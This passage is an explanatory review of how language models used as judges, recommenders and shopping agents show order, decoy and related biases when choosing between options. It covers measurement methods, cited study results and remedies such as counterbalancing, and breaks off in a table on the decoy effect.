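# Order, decoy, prior and authority effects in the choices of language models

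## How a language model compares options, and when its choice counts as biased

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of these tasks involve comparing options, such as deciding which of two summaries is better, which vacuum cleaner suits a small flat, or which of eight toothpastes to order. Researchers who test models on such comparisons find that the answers shift with irrelevant details. Models can also give too much weight to relevant ones.

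Four effects recur in these experiments. An *order effect*, or position bias, is a change in choice that comes only from where or when an option appears. A *decoy effect* is a shift towards one of two options after a third is added. The third is worse than that option in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. A *prior effect* is the influence of what the model already associates with an option, such as its brand, apart from the information it is given. An *authority effect* is a shift that comes from attributing a claim or endorsement to an expert, an institution or a publication.

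### Judge, recommender, buyer

Models compare options in three roles. A *model judge* grades or compares texts, often the output of other models, because having people read everything is slow and expensive. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test of four judges, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries, with every pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they reversed their verdict by picking the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

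A recommender narrows the options and leaves the decision to a person, whose own biases can then also affect the choice. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, give the example of ChatGPT's shopping research, which writes buying guides around a user's needs. In their mathematical model of a market, an assistant can rank every product correctly and still leave some consumers worse off, because the second product on the shortlist makes the price of the best one stand out.

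A *buyer agent* makes the selection itself, with tools such as a web browser and a shopping cart. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told models to act as a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements. Each model received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to put one in the cart.

People can already hand over some of their shopping to AI assistants. More than 400 million customers used Amazon's Alexa for Shopping in the year before the company's October 2026 results, including those who only asked it questions (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). On October 15, Google opened its Universal Cart, which gathers items from several retailers in Search and the Gemini app, to US users (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). On November 13,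 OpenAI introduced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*).

Retailers are divided about outside shopping agents. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet. Jassy has an interest in saying so, since Amazon wants its own assistant to be the main one in its store, but the outside agents are new and restricted.

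For now, a person usually approves the purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). This review can catch a wrong item, but it is much less useful for noticing a better item that the agent passed over. OpenAI expects users eventually to set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead of approving each purchase separately.

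### From a list of options to a choice rate

In all three roles, the model receives a single sequence containing the instructions, then the first option, then the second and any others. It gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the instructions ask for only a letter, the choice can depend on a single token, with perhaps a 70% probability for "A" and 30% for "B". If the model writes out its reasoning first, that text becomes part of the sequence and can greatly change the probabilities of the final letter.

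Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question and report a *choice rate*, the share of runs in which the model picked a given option. The temperature setting controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so researchers usually ask about many different products or texts instead of repeating one question. They can also read the probabilities of the option letters directly. These probabilities can disagree with the model's written answer, and when they do, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered, according to earlier work cited in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

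Some recent systems are the one exception to this account, because they pick among preset options without generating text. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested three of these "decision models" as agents and found that they too respond to nudges in the design of a web page.

A model's choice rate shows a preference, which may be sensible. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time from a set of eight fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time from the same set. We can't tell from these rates alone which model, if any, is biased.

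### Changing one thing at a time

To find a bias, an experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and compares the choice rates. For order effects, the standard is *permutation invariance*: the probability of choosing an option should stay the same however one shuffles the list. If L is a list of options and π(L) is the same list in another order, then for every option j

P(j | L) = P(j | π(L)).

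An ordinary language model isn't guaranteed to make the same choice when its options are reordered, because a shuffled list is a different sequence of text. Some other architectures guarantee this by design. *Maya a1* (2026) gives the example of set-style encoders, which process the options as an unordered collection.

*Counterbalancing* means showing each option equally often in each position, so that order cannot favour one of them on average. It also lets researchers separate a preference for an option from a preference for a position. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports a test on 1,508 pairs of sentences, where one sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype. With written reasoning switched off, one model's preference for the stereotypical sentence was 0.353 when that sentence came first and 0.939 when it came second. The mean, 0.646, is the model's preference for the stereotype,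 and the gap, 0.586, is the effect of position. An experimenter who had always put the stereotypical sentence first would have concluded that the model avoids stereotypes.

The same model favoured the other position when its reasoning was switched on, so position bias does not always favour the first option. It can also exist without favouring any position overall. *Bits or permutations?* splits position bias into a *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the choice changes with the order, and a *positional skew*, which measures how far the choices on those questions concentrate on particular positions. A model can have a high flip rate but little skew, in which case its errors look like noise in the totals even though many individual verdicts depend on the order.

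A model that keeps answering "A" may be biased toward the first position or toward the letter itself. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless codes (ZK, MP, RV and QT) and varied their order. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position. Grok 3 chose whichever code came first all 50 times.

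Randomness can also look like bias. To control for it, Satla and Nagaraj sent some prompts a second time unchanged. When they relabelled the options on 50 reasoning questions, GPT-4o changed 11 answers. Its score stayed at 39 out of 50 because five right answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right. Repeating the identical prompt changed four answers, so some of those 11 changes probably had nothing to do with the labels.

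The same subtraction measures the effect of order. Across 18 model versions, reordering the options changed the answer more often than exact repetition did, by about 8 percentage points (pp). The excess was about 17 pp in a second group of ten versions and 0.6 pp in a third group of 13, which is compatible with no effect. The groups differ in both models and settings, so we can't tell from this comparison why the third group's excess was so small.

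Counterbalancing can also reduce bias. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes earlier work on two tasks with 20 options each, in which researchers averaged a model's probabilities over 20 rotations of the list and corrected for its bias toward certain labels. The flip rate fell from 33% to 14% and 18%, but each decision took 20 passes through the model.

### Utility and the logit choice rule

With two options, comparing choice rates is enough. With eight products that differ in price, rating and position all at once, researchers need a way to separate the influences. The usual one comes from economics. Each option j gets a number U_j, its *utility*, and the *logit choice rule* turns these numbers into probabilities:

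P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k).

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on differences in utility, since adding the same amount to every U_j leaves them unchanged.

Suppose kettle A has a utility of 0.5 and kettle B a utility of 0. Then exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and exp(0) is 1, so the chance of choosing A is 1.65/2.65, or 62%. Now let the first place on the page add 0.7 to whichever kettle stands there. With A first, the difference grows to 1.2 and A's share rises to 77%. With B first, the difference is −0.2 and A's share drops to 45%. The better kettle now loses more often than it wins, purely because of the layout. Counterbalancing gives an average of 61%, close to the 62% that A would get without any position effect. (It is not exactly 62% because the rule is curved. Averaging the utility differences, 1.2 and −0.2, does recover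 0.5.)

Researchers run this calculation in reverse by recording thousands of choices and looking for the utilities that fit them best. Allouah and colleagues write a product's utility as a sum of terms for its row and column, its badges, the logarithm of its price, its rating, the logarithm of its number of reviews, and a constant for the product itself. Adding 1 to an option's utility multiplies its odds against any other option by about 2.7. Utility here summarises behaviour and does not imply that the model wants anything. Under this rule, a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. This restriction is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a decoy violates it by changing those odds.

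Modellers also use the rule to simulate markets. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), the best position on the page is worth up to 1.30 units of utility to a simulated agent, while all the differences in price and quality together span about 0.15. A product that was worse than its only rival by the full 0.15 would therefore win about 76% of the time if it had the best position and the rival had no position bonus. These inputs are assumptions calibrated to earlier studies, so the result illustrates what a large position effect would do.

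### Which responses are errors

Order and decoys carry no information about quality in a randomised test, so any response to them is an error. In a real shop, the first result may be first because many buyers liked it, and a model could have learned this from its training data. Shuffling the products removes that link. If the model still responds to order, the user's purchase depends on the shuffle, even if the habit is excusable because the model has no way of knowing about the shuffle. Similarly, adding a decoy kettle that is worse than A is no reason to think better of A against B.

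"Error" here refers to the pattern of choices, not to any single choice. Satla and Nagaraj point out that when every option is acceptable, no single choice is wrong, even if the model always takes the first. The pattern does harm when a better option is in a position the model doesn't favor, or when a seller can pay for the position it does.

Brands, ratings and endorsements need different treatment because they can carry information. A maker's record with past washing machines is some evidence about the next one, and an expert's opinion often deserves weight. A model's response to such a cue is an error only when it is larger than the evidence warrants, and it's hard to establish how large a response the evidence warrants.

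The size of a shift in choice rates does not by itself show whether an agent is biased. Suppose a "best seller" badge goes with extra quality worth $2 to the average buyer. Given two otherwise identical kettles at the same price, an agent should choose the one with the badge 100% of the time. If that kettle costs $5 more, choosing it is a mistake. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that the model o4 Mini favoured higher-rated products by 81.2 percentage points, and treats such sensitivity as a bias, partly because customer ratings often track objective quality poorly. But even a weak sign of quality is worth following when two products are otherwise alike. How much an agent gives up to get the higher rating is stronger evidence of overweighting.

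An agent can also respond too little to a relevant difference between options. When Allouah and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, it failed to choose the higher-rated product about 15% of the time.

### The same effects in people

Psychologists and marketing researchers studied all four effects in people long before anyone tested language models for them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the decoy effect in 1982. In a 1964 experiment by Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl, beer drinkers rated their usual brand higher only when they could see the label. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found in 1951 that the same article changed more opinions when readers believed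 it came from a trustworthy source.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) summarises research which found that human shoppers look more often at the centre of a display and at the middle shelves, and that what they look at predicts what they buy. A model that receives a plain text list does not look at a display, so a similar position bias in its choices must have a different cause.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether models make human-like choices for the same reasons people do. They collected 140,000 choices by 12 models between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat, and others as a routine replacement or a practical choice. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, as people do, and the average model did so more than twice as often. One theory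 of human choice holds that the framing shifts attention, so someone who thinks of jam as a luxury cares more about quality and less about price. In the ten models whose probabilities the researchers could read, only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both more weight on quality and less on price. The comparison assumes the theory is right about people, since the researchers did not put the same questions to human participants.

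## Swapping two answers: order effects in model judges

The simplest way to find an order effect in a model judge is to have it compare the same two answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge picks between answer A and answer B, then does so again in a fresh conversation where B comes first. If it picks the same text both times, order made no difference to that pair. It may instead pick the same position both times, which means it chose a different text each time.

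The *swap-flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict follows the slot, and *order consistency* is the share on which it follows the text. When the judge has to name a winner, the two add up to 100%. Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, each answer 100 questions, and the judge compares the answers in both orders:

| The judge's two verdicts | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| X both times | 40 |
| Y both times | 30 |
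| The first answer both times | 24 |
| The second answer both times | 6 |

The flip rate is 30% and order consistency is 70%. X wins 64 comparisons when its answers come first (40 + 24) and 46 when they come second (40 + 6), so someone who ran only one order would report either a comfortable win for X or a narrow loss. On each of the 30 flipped pairs, the judge picked a different answer in each order, so if one answer is better, one of the two verdicts is wrong.

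Swapping the two answers reveals order effects without anyone having to say which answer is better. But it detects only order effects, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score.

Randomness alone does not explain the flips. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models as judges with random sampling turned off. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

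### The first findings, in 2023

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented order effects in 2023, in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, published the same year, GPT-4 compared answers by Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with answers by ChatGPT on 80 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted on 37 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

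Against a weaker opponent, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of GPT-4's comparisons in either position. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only 4 of the 80 questions, but it still changed ChatGPT's on 42.

### Four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries

Those judges are long obsolete, but newer ones also change their verdicts when the answers are swapped, as the four summary judges mentioned earlier did. For that test, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles. They first held every summary to about 10% of the article's length, because the longer summary had won 74% of the decided comparisons between drafts with no length control. With lengths matched, the longer summary won 57%.

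The researchers swapped the two summaries and also put the article either before or after them. They ran every setup once with a forced choice and once with "Equal" as a third option. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the verdicts before and after the swap disagreed.

| Judge | Article first, forced | Article first, with Equal | Summaries first, forced | Summaries first, with Equal |
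| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2 | 38.6 | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 30.8 |

Adding an Equal option raised disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings, even though it lets the judge call a tie when it can't tell the summaries apart. Part of the reason is that the judge can now also disagree with itself by calling a pair equal in one order and naming a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were "equal" in one order only. That is a milder inconsistency than naming opposite winners, so I would not take the higher total as a sign of a worse judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first used the option on only one pair out of 1,200, yet its disagreement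 rose by 17 percentage points. Mentioning a tie in the instructions seems to have changed which summaries it picked.

The option did help when combined with a second change, which had the judge write an assessment of each summary's accuracy, informativeness, coherence and fluency before comparing the two on each criterion. With both changes, disagreement was between 11% and 36%, compared with 33% to 82% for the same criterion-by-criterion comparison with neither. Most of this consistency came from ties. The judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A tie may well be the right verdict on two summaries of the same length and similar content, but no person rated the summaries, so we don't know.

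### Moving the right answer from A to D

A question with a known answer allows a different test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. They ran the whole test four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. Their measure is the gap between the best and worst results:

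Δ = (highest accuracy over the four positions) − (lowest accuracy over the four positions).

A model unaffected by order would have a Δ near zero, but chance would keep it slightly above zero because Δ compares the best of four scores with the worst. The table shows Δ in percentage points for four of the eight models tested. "Direct" means the model answered at once, and "step by step" means the prompt asked it to reason first. The last column gives the lowest and highest Δ across Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

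| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 12.8 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 to 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 to 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning greatly reduce position bias. That holds on average, but there are some large exceptions. GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 pp in Chinese even when it reasoned first. Each Chinese run had 1,425 questions, so sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and the researchers don't explain it. Qwen3-32B varied by 29.5 pp in Arabic but 2.6 pp in Chinese. A low score in English evidently doesn't reliably predict a low score in other languages.

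Solved examples in the prompt can also widen the gap. When the prompt included five questions with their answers, Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English grew from 15.3 to 56.9 pp, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, grew from 1.6 to 10.1 pp. The researchers suspect that some letters are correct more often than others in such examples, which would teach the model to prefer those letters.

### Are the flips mostly near-ties?

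In the two studies, changing the order of the answers reverses a quarter to a half of model judges' verdicts but moves a good model's score on MMLU in English by a few points. Some of this difference comes from the measures. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right. Of the other 20, it gets ten right only when the correct answer is at A, and ten only when it is at B. Its accuracy is 90% both times, so Δ is zero, but a flip rate counts all 20 questions on which order decided the outcome.

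The rest of the difference could come from the questions. If a model can reliably identify Canberra as the capital of Australia, moving Canberra down the list should matter little, but when two summaries are about equally good, their order can determine which one the model picks. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* proposed this explanation in 2023, attributing order effects to uncertainty among the top few options combined with a bias towards certain positions.

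Testing this requires a measure of how close two options are that does not come from the judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human marks. Six judges compared pairs from each collection in both orders, and all six were more consistent on the distant pairs in both collections. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. On the essays, the figures were 62% and 84%.

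*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on questions with a right answer. The researchers first had a small model, Qwen3-8B, score each option alone, so that order could not affect the scores, and used these scores to measure the model's confidence. Then they gave it all 20 options together and shuffled them. Shuffling changed 7% of the answers when the separate scores gave the top option at least 99.9% of the probability, 30% when they gave it between 80% and 90%, and more than a third when they gave it less than 80%. When an answer changed, the old or the new one was among the model's top three options over 90% of the time.

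When the model saw the whole list, the probability it gave its answer averaged between 93% and 99.5%, whether the answer was firm or fragile. A developer who looks only at that probability will mistake near-random choices for firm ones.

Other results support the same conclusion. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that when 20,000 comparisons were re-run in the opposite order, the verdict flipped on 28% of the pairs that the judges had called close, 11% of the clear ones and 2% of the very clear ones. This is weaker evidence, since the judges supplied the margins themselves. In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024), order mattered less on questions that the models answered correctly. *Maya a1* reports 42% accuracy on questions where a model's answer depended on the order, and 79% on the rest.

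One finding does not fit the near-tie explanation so well. Zarei and colleagues checked whether the pairs their judges flipped on were more alike than the others, and found that they were only slightly more alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868. I don't think this is strong evidence against the explanation. Nearly all the pairs in that study were close to begin with, and text similarity is a poor measure of a gap in quality, since two summaries can share nearly all their wording and differ in one wrong figure. Still, the study whose flip rates are cited most here gives the explanation little direct support.

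Which pairs are near-ties also depends on the judge. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest in Brocai and Becker's test, reversed its verdict on about half of even the most distant pairs. Order can also affect answers to questions that have a right answer, when the model doesn't know it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed 27.7% of the answers of GPT-6 Luna, a recent low-cost OpenAI model. That is about the flip rate of the better summary judges. The two results are reasonably consistent if "near-tie" means that the model can't separate the options, even if an expert could.

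If flips occur mostly on close pairs, they distort a ranking less than you would expect from the flip rate. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet the rankings that Brocai and Becker computed from the models' verdicts agreed with the teachers about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Each text was compared many times, so the errors on close pairs largely averaged out, which can't happen when someone makes a single choice between two close options.

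### What reasoning changes

If uncertainty makes models sensitive to order, reasoning should help where it can resolve that uncertainty. On MMLU, it mostly does. Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap by two thirds, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 varied even less in its "thinking" mode, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They call thinking models nearly immune to position bias, although they tested the mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 did not benefit. Its largest gap in English, 8.1 pp, came when the prompt contained five examples with worked reasoning.

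The law school admission test gave similar results. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave it to eight reasoning models and found that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on their performance. Six scored between 93% and 99% on a set of 1,037 questions, so order could have determined whether they were right on only a small share of questions. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, which is a real possibility for the two small models that scored 57% and 63%.

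Asking a model to reason before it chooses can increase its position bias when there is no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of four small models on economic choices that depend on attitude to risk. When the models were prompted to explain their reasoning first, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model favoured the opposite position, and more strongly. One possible reason is that a model that starts writing in favour of one option then builds on its own text. These models have eight or nine billion parameters, far fewer than the ones people would use for important choices, and shopping agents need to be tested separately.

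### Where the preference for a slot comes from

Order effects come partly from how language models process text. *Attention* lets a model use information from other tokens as it processes each one. Most language models apply *causal masking*, which limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The model also needs *position encoding*, which marks where each token is in the text. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) points out that the rest of the network processes text the same way wherever it appears, so order can affect the output only through causal masking and position encoding.

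*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking favours early text, and increasingly so with more layers. A toy case makes the reason visible. Take three tokens and let each one draw equally on everything it can see. After one layer, the third token is an even mix, one third from each. But the second token is by now half made of the first. In the next layer the third token mixes all three again, and the first token reaches it by several routes:

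- first token: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%
- second token: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 28%
- third token: (1/3) / 3 = 11%

Real models learn where to direct their attention and have dozens of layers, and their position encodings often have the opposite effect, favouring nearby text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines these effects and often arrives at a U-shape, with the most influence at the beginning and the end. Li and colleagues saw this shape when they hid an answer in one of 20 documents, but on multiple-choice questions they saw a general advantage for the first position.

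These theories explain how order can matter, but they are much worse at predicting which slot a judge will favour, because a bad answer might do worse if it gets more attention. The favoured slot also varies a great deal. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only a slight preference. In Brocai and Becker's test, when swapping the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model favoured the first slot 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for essays. The model was the same, so something in the task or the prompt must have determined which slot it favoured.

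Zarei and colleagues found that the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article in seven of their eight settings. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose, in both orders, whichever summary was printed first on 52% of pairs and whichever was printed second on 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second in both orders on 26% of pairs and the first on 7%.

The other proposed cause is a preference for a label such as "A", perhaps because it is more common in the training text. Li and colleagues' design can't separate this from a preference for the first position, since the letters always ran from A to D down the list. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) removed the labels from MMLU questions given to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Its choices became about half as uneven, on a standard measure of distance from an even spread, and its accuracy barely changed (67.6%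 to 67.1%). So labels probably account for some of the effect in that model. When the researchers also shuffled the order, accuracy fell to 24%, about what guessing would give. They attribute this to the loss of a shortcut, but it seems at least as likely that the model's answers no longer matched the options.

Either kind of preference can raise or lower a test score. Jeong and colleagues also moved the correct answers to the slots that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

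### Swapping and averaging

The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and average the results. If it picks a different answer each time, each answer gets half a win. This counterbalances order within each pair, so the combined result no longer depends on which answer came first, but it does not reduce the judge's bias.

The cost is that every flipped pair becomes a tie, which pulls the totals towards 50%. If a share d of pairs flips, and X wins a share c of the stable ones, then

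X's averaged win rate = (1 − d) × c + d / 2.

In the example at the start, X won 40 of the 70 stable pairs, or 57%. Its averaged win rate is only slightly lower, at 0.7 × 57% + 15% = 55%. If the judge had flipped on 80% of pairs, the same 57% preference would have given an averaged win rate of 51%, and it would take far more comparisons to distinguish that from no preference.

Discarding the flipped pairs is no better as a general rule, since they are often the real near-ties, and it doesn't guarantee that the remaining verdicts are right. For the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, stable verdicts matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time. (Flipped ones matched it about half the time, but they have to: one of the two verdicts is always right.)

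Swapping also doubles the number of calls to the model. For short texts the added cost is small. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, paid between 0.8 and 1.8 US cents per 1,000 decisions for GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's batch prices, on tasks such as classifying tweets. Long answers and judges that reason at length cost much more, and comparing texts in pairs already takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second call by predicting a flip from the model's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, their predictor ranked the two correctly 62% to 85% of the time. That might help decide which pairs to run again, though they did not test how many calls it would save.

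Averaging over every order soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows, since four options have 24 orders and 20 have more than two quintillion. The common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each option appears in each position once. For K options, this takes K calls, each containing all K options. Some order dependence remains, because neighbouring options stay neighbours in nearly every rotation, and a different starting order produces a different set of rotations. Huang and colleagues found that, for GPT-6 Luna on MMLU-Pro, rotation reduced the share of changed answers from 27.7% to 15.0% and raised accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8%.

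The paper's own method, Runoff, scores each option alone, keeps the best few and rotates only those, starting from an order set by the scores. It doesn't use the original order, so shuffling the options can't change the answer unless the model responds differently to identical requests. With 20 options and three finalists, the model reads 29 options, counting repeats, instead of the 400 that full rotation requires. Runoff is slightly less accurate than full rotation on questions that need reasoning, because the first round sometimes eliminates the right answer.

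Order dependence is also harder to measure when a question has more options. With two options, swapping them once reveals whether the order changes the answer. With five options, according to *Maya a1*, two random orders reveal only 56% of the questions on which some reordering would change the answer, and with twelve options only 48%. A flip rate from a single shuffle therefore underestimates how many answers depend on the order.

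### How order can hide or imitate another preference

Averaging can also mislead when a judge flips more on some comparisons than on others. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues gave models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models favoured the model-written descriptions, which the researchers called AI–AI bias. Five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them, and every pair appeared in both orders.

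Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether models also favour their own writing over other models'. The records showed which position the model had picked for 27 combinations of writer and chooser. Across these combinations, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 picked the first text only 11% of the time when it judged GPT-4's film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time when it judged Mixtral's product descriptions.

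In Żatuchin's comparison, Llama's apparent bias against its own product descriptions and Mixtral's apparent bias towards its own came almost entirely from differences in how often position decided the choice. In the raw figures, Llama chose its own descriptions 19.5 pp less often than the baseline. But position decided 72% of these items, against 26% in the baseline, which pulled Llama's result towards 50%. Among the items where the choice stayed the same when the order was swapped, Llama's figure was 1.9 pp above the baseline. Mixtral's apparent preference for its own descriptions was 12.1 pp in the raw figures and 0.2 pp among the stable items.

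Across all the data, Żatuchin estimates that models favour their own writing by 1.9 pp (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6 pp). That is compatible with no preference, and a preference of 5 pp would very probably have shown up in the data. Laurito and colleagues' main finding still holds. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Position bias can't have produced a preference that strong, and may have hidden part of it, because averaging over both orders pulls results towards 50%.

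## Adding a worse third option: the decoy effect

A shop can influence a customer's choice between two products by adding a third. Suppose kettle A costs $40 and scores 70 for quality, and kettle B costs $60 and scores 90. The choice depends on whether 20 more points of quality are worth another $20 to the customer. The shop then adds a third kettle that costs $65 and scores 85. It is worse than B on both price and quality, so nobody who can buy B has a reason to buy it. Compared with A, it costs more but scores higher.

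Researchers call this *asymmetric dominance*, since B beats the third kettle in every respect and A does not. B is the *target*, A is the *competitor* and the third kettle is the *decoy*. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto found that people chose the target more often when a decoy was added. This contradicted the expectation that a new option takes customers mainly from the options it most resembles, since the decoy resembles the target.

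### Regularity and independence

The effect breaks two rules of consistent choice. *Regularity* is the weaker rule: adding an option cannot raise the choice rate of any option that was already there. With D for the decoy,

P(B | A, B, D) ≤ P(B | A, B).

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the restriction built into the logit choice rule, is stricter, because it fixes the odds between A and B:

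P(A | A, B, D) / P(B | A, B, D) = P(A | A, B) / P(B | A, B).

Suppose a model picks each kettle half the time when there are only two. Here are three possible results of adding the decoy:

| A | B | Decoy | Regularity | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 49% | 2% | holds | holds |
| 44% | 50% | 6% | holds | broken |
| 40% | 58% | 2% | broken | broken |

In the second row, the decoy takes all its customers from A, so the odds of choosing B over A rise but B's share stays the same. Adding the decoy increases B's share only in the third row. The two main experiments on language models measure the change in the target's share, so the second row would score zero. A model that picks the decoy when it would otherwise have picked B pushes the score below zero.

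A simple rule can produce the third row. A shopper ranks the kettles on price and on quality, adds each kettle's two ranks, and picks the one with the lowest total. With only A and B, each comes first once and second once, so they tie at 3. With the decoy added, the price order is A, B, decoy and the quality order is B, decoy, A, so B still totals 3 but A totals 4 and loses. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that combining separate rankings can reverse a choice in this way. Nobody has shown that language models do anything similar.

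### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, ran the first systematic test of the decoy effect in language models. They wrote 432 control questions, each with two options, and 5,184 treatment questions that added a decoy. The options were frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a quality rating and a price taken from the range in US shops. The decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or by both. The target was the more expensive of the two original options in some questions and the cheaper in others. The researchers presented the options in every possible order.

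They compared models before and after *instruction tuning* to find out whether the effect comes from it. Instruction tuning is the additional training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. The table shows by how many percentage points the decoy changed the target's share.

| Model | Training | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | text prediction only | −15 | −17 |
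| DaVinci-002 | instruction-tuned | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | also trained on human feedback | −2 | 8 |
| T5 | text prediction only | 2 | −15 |
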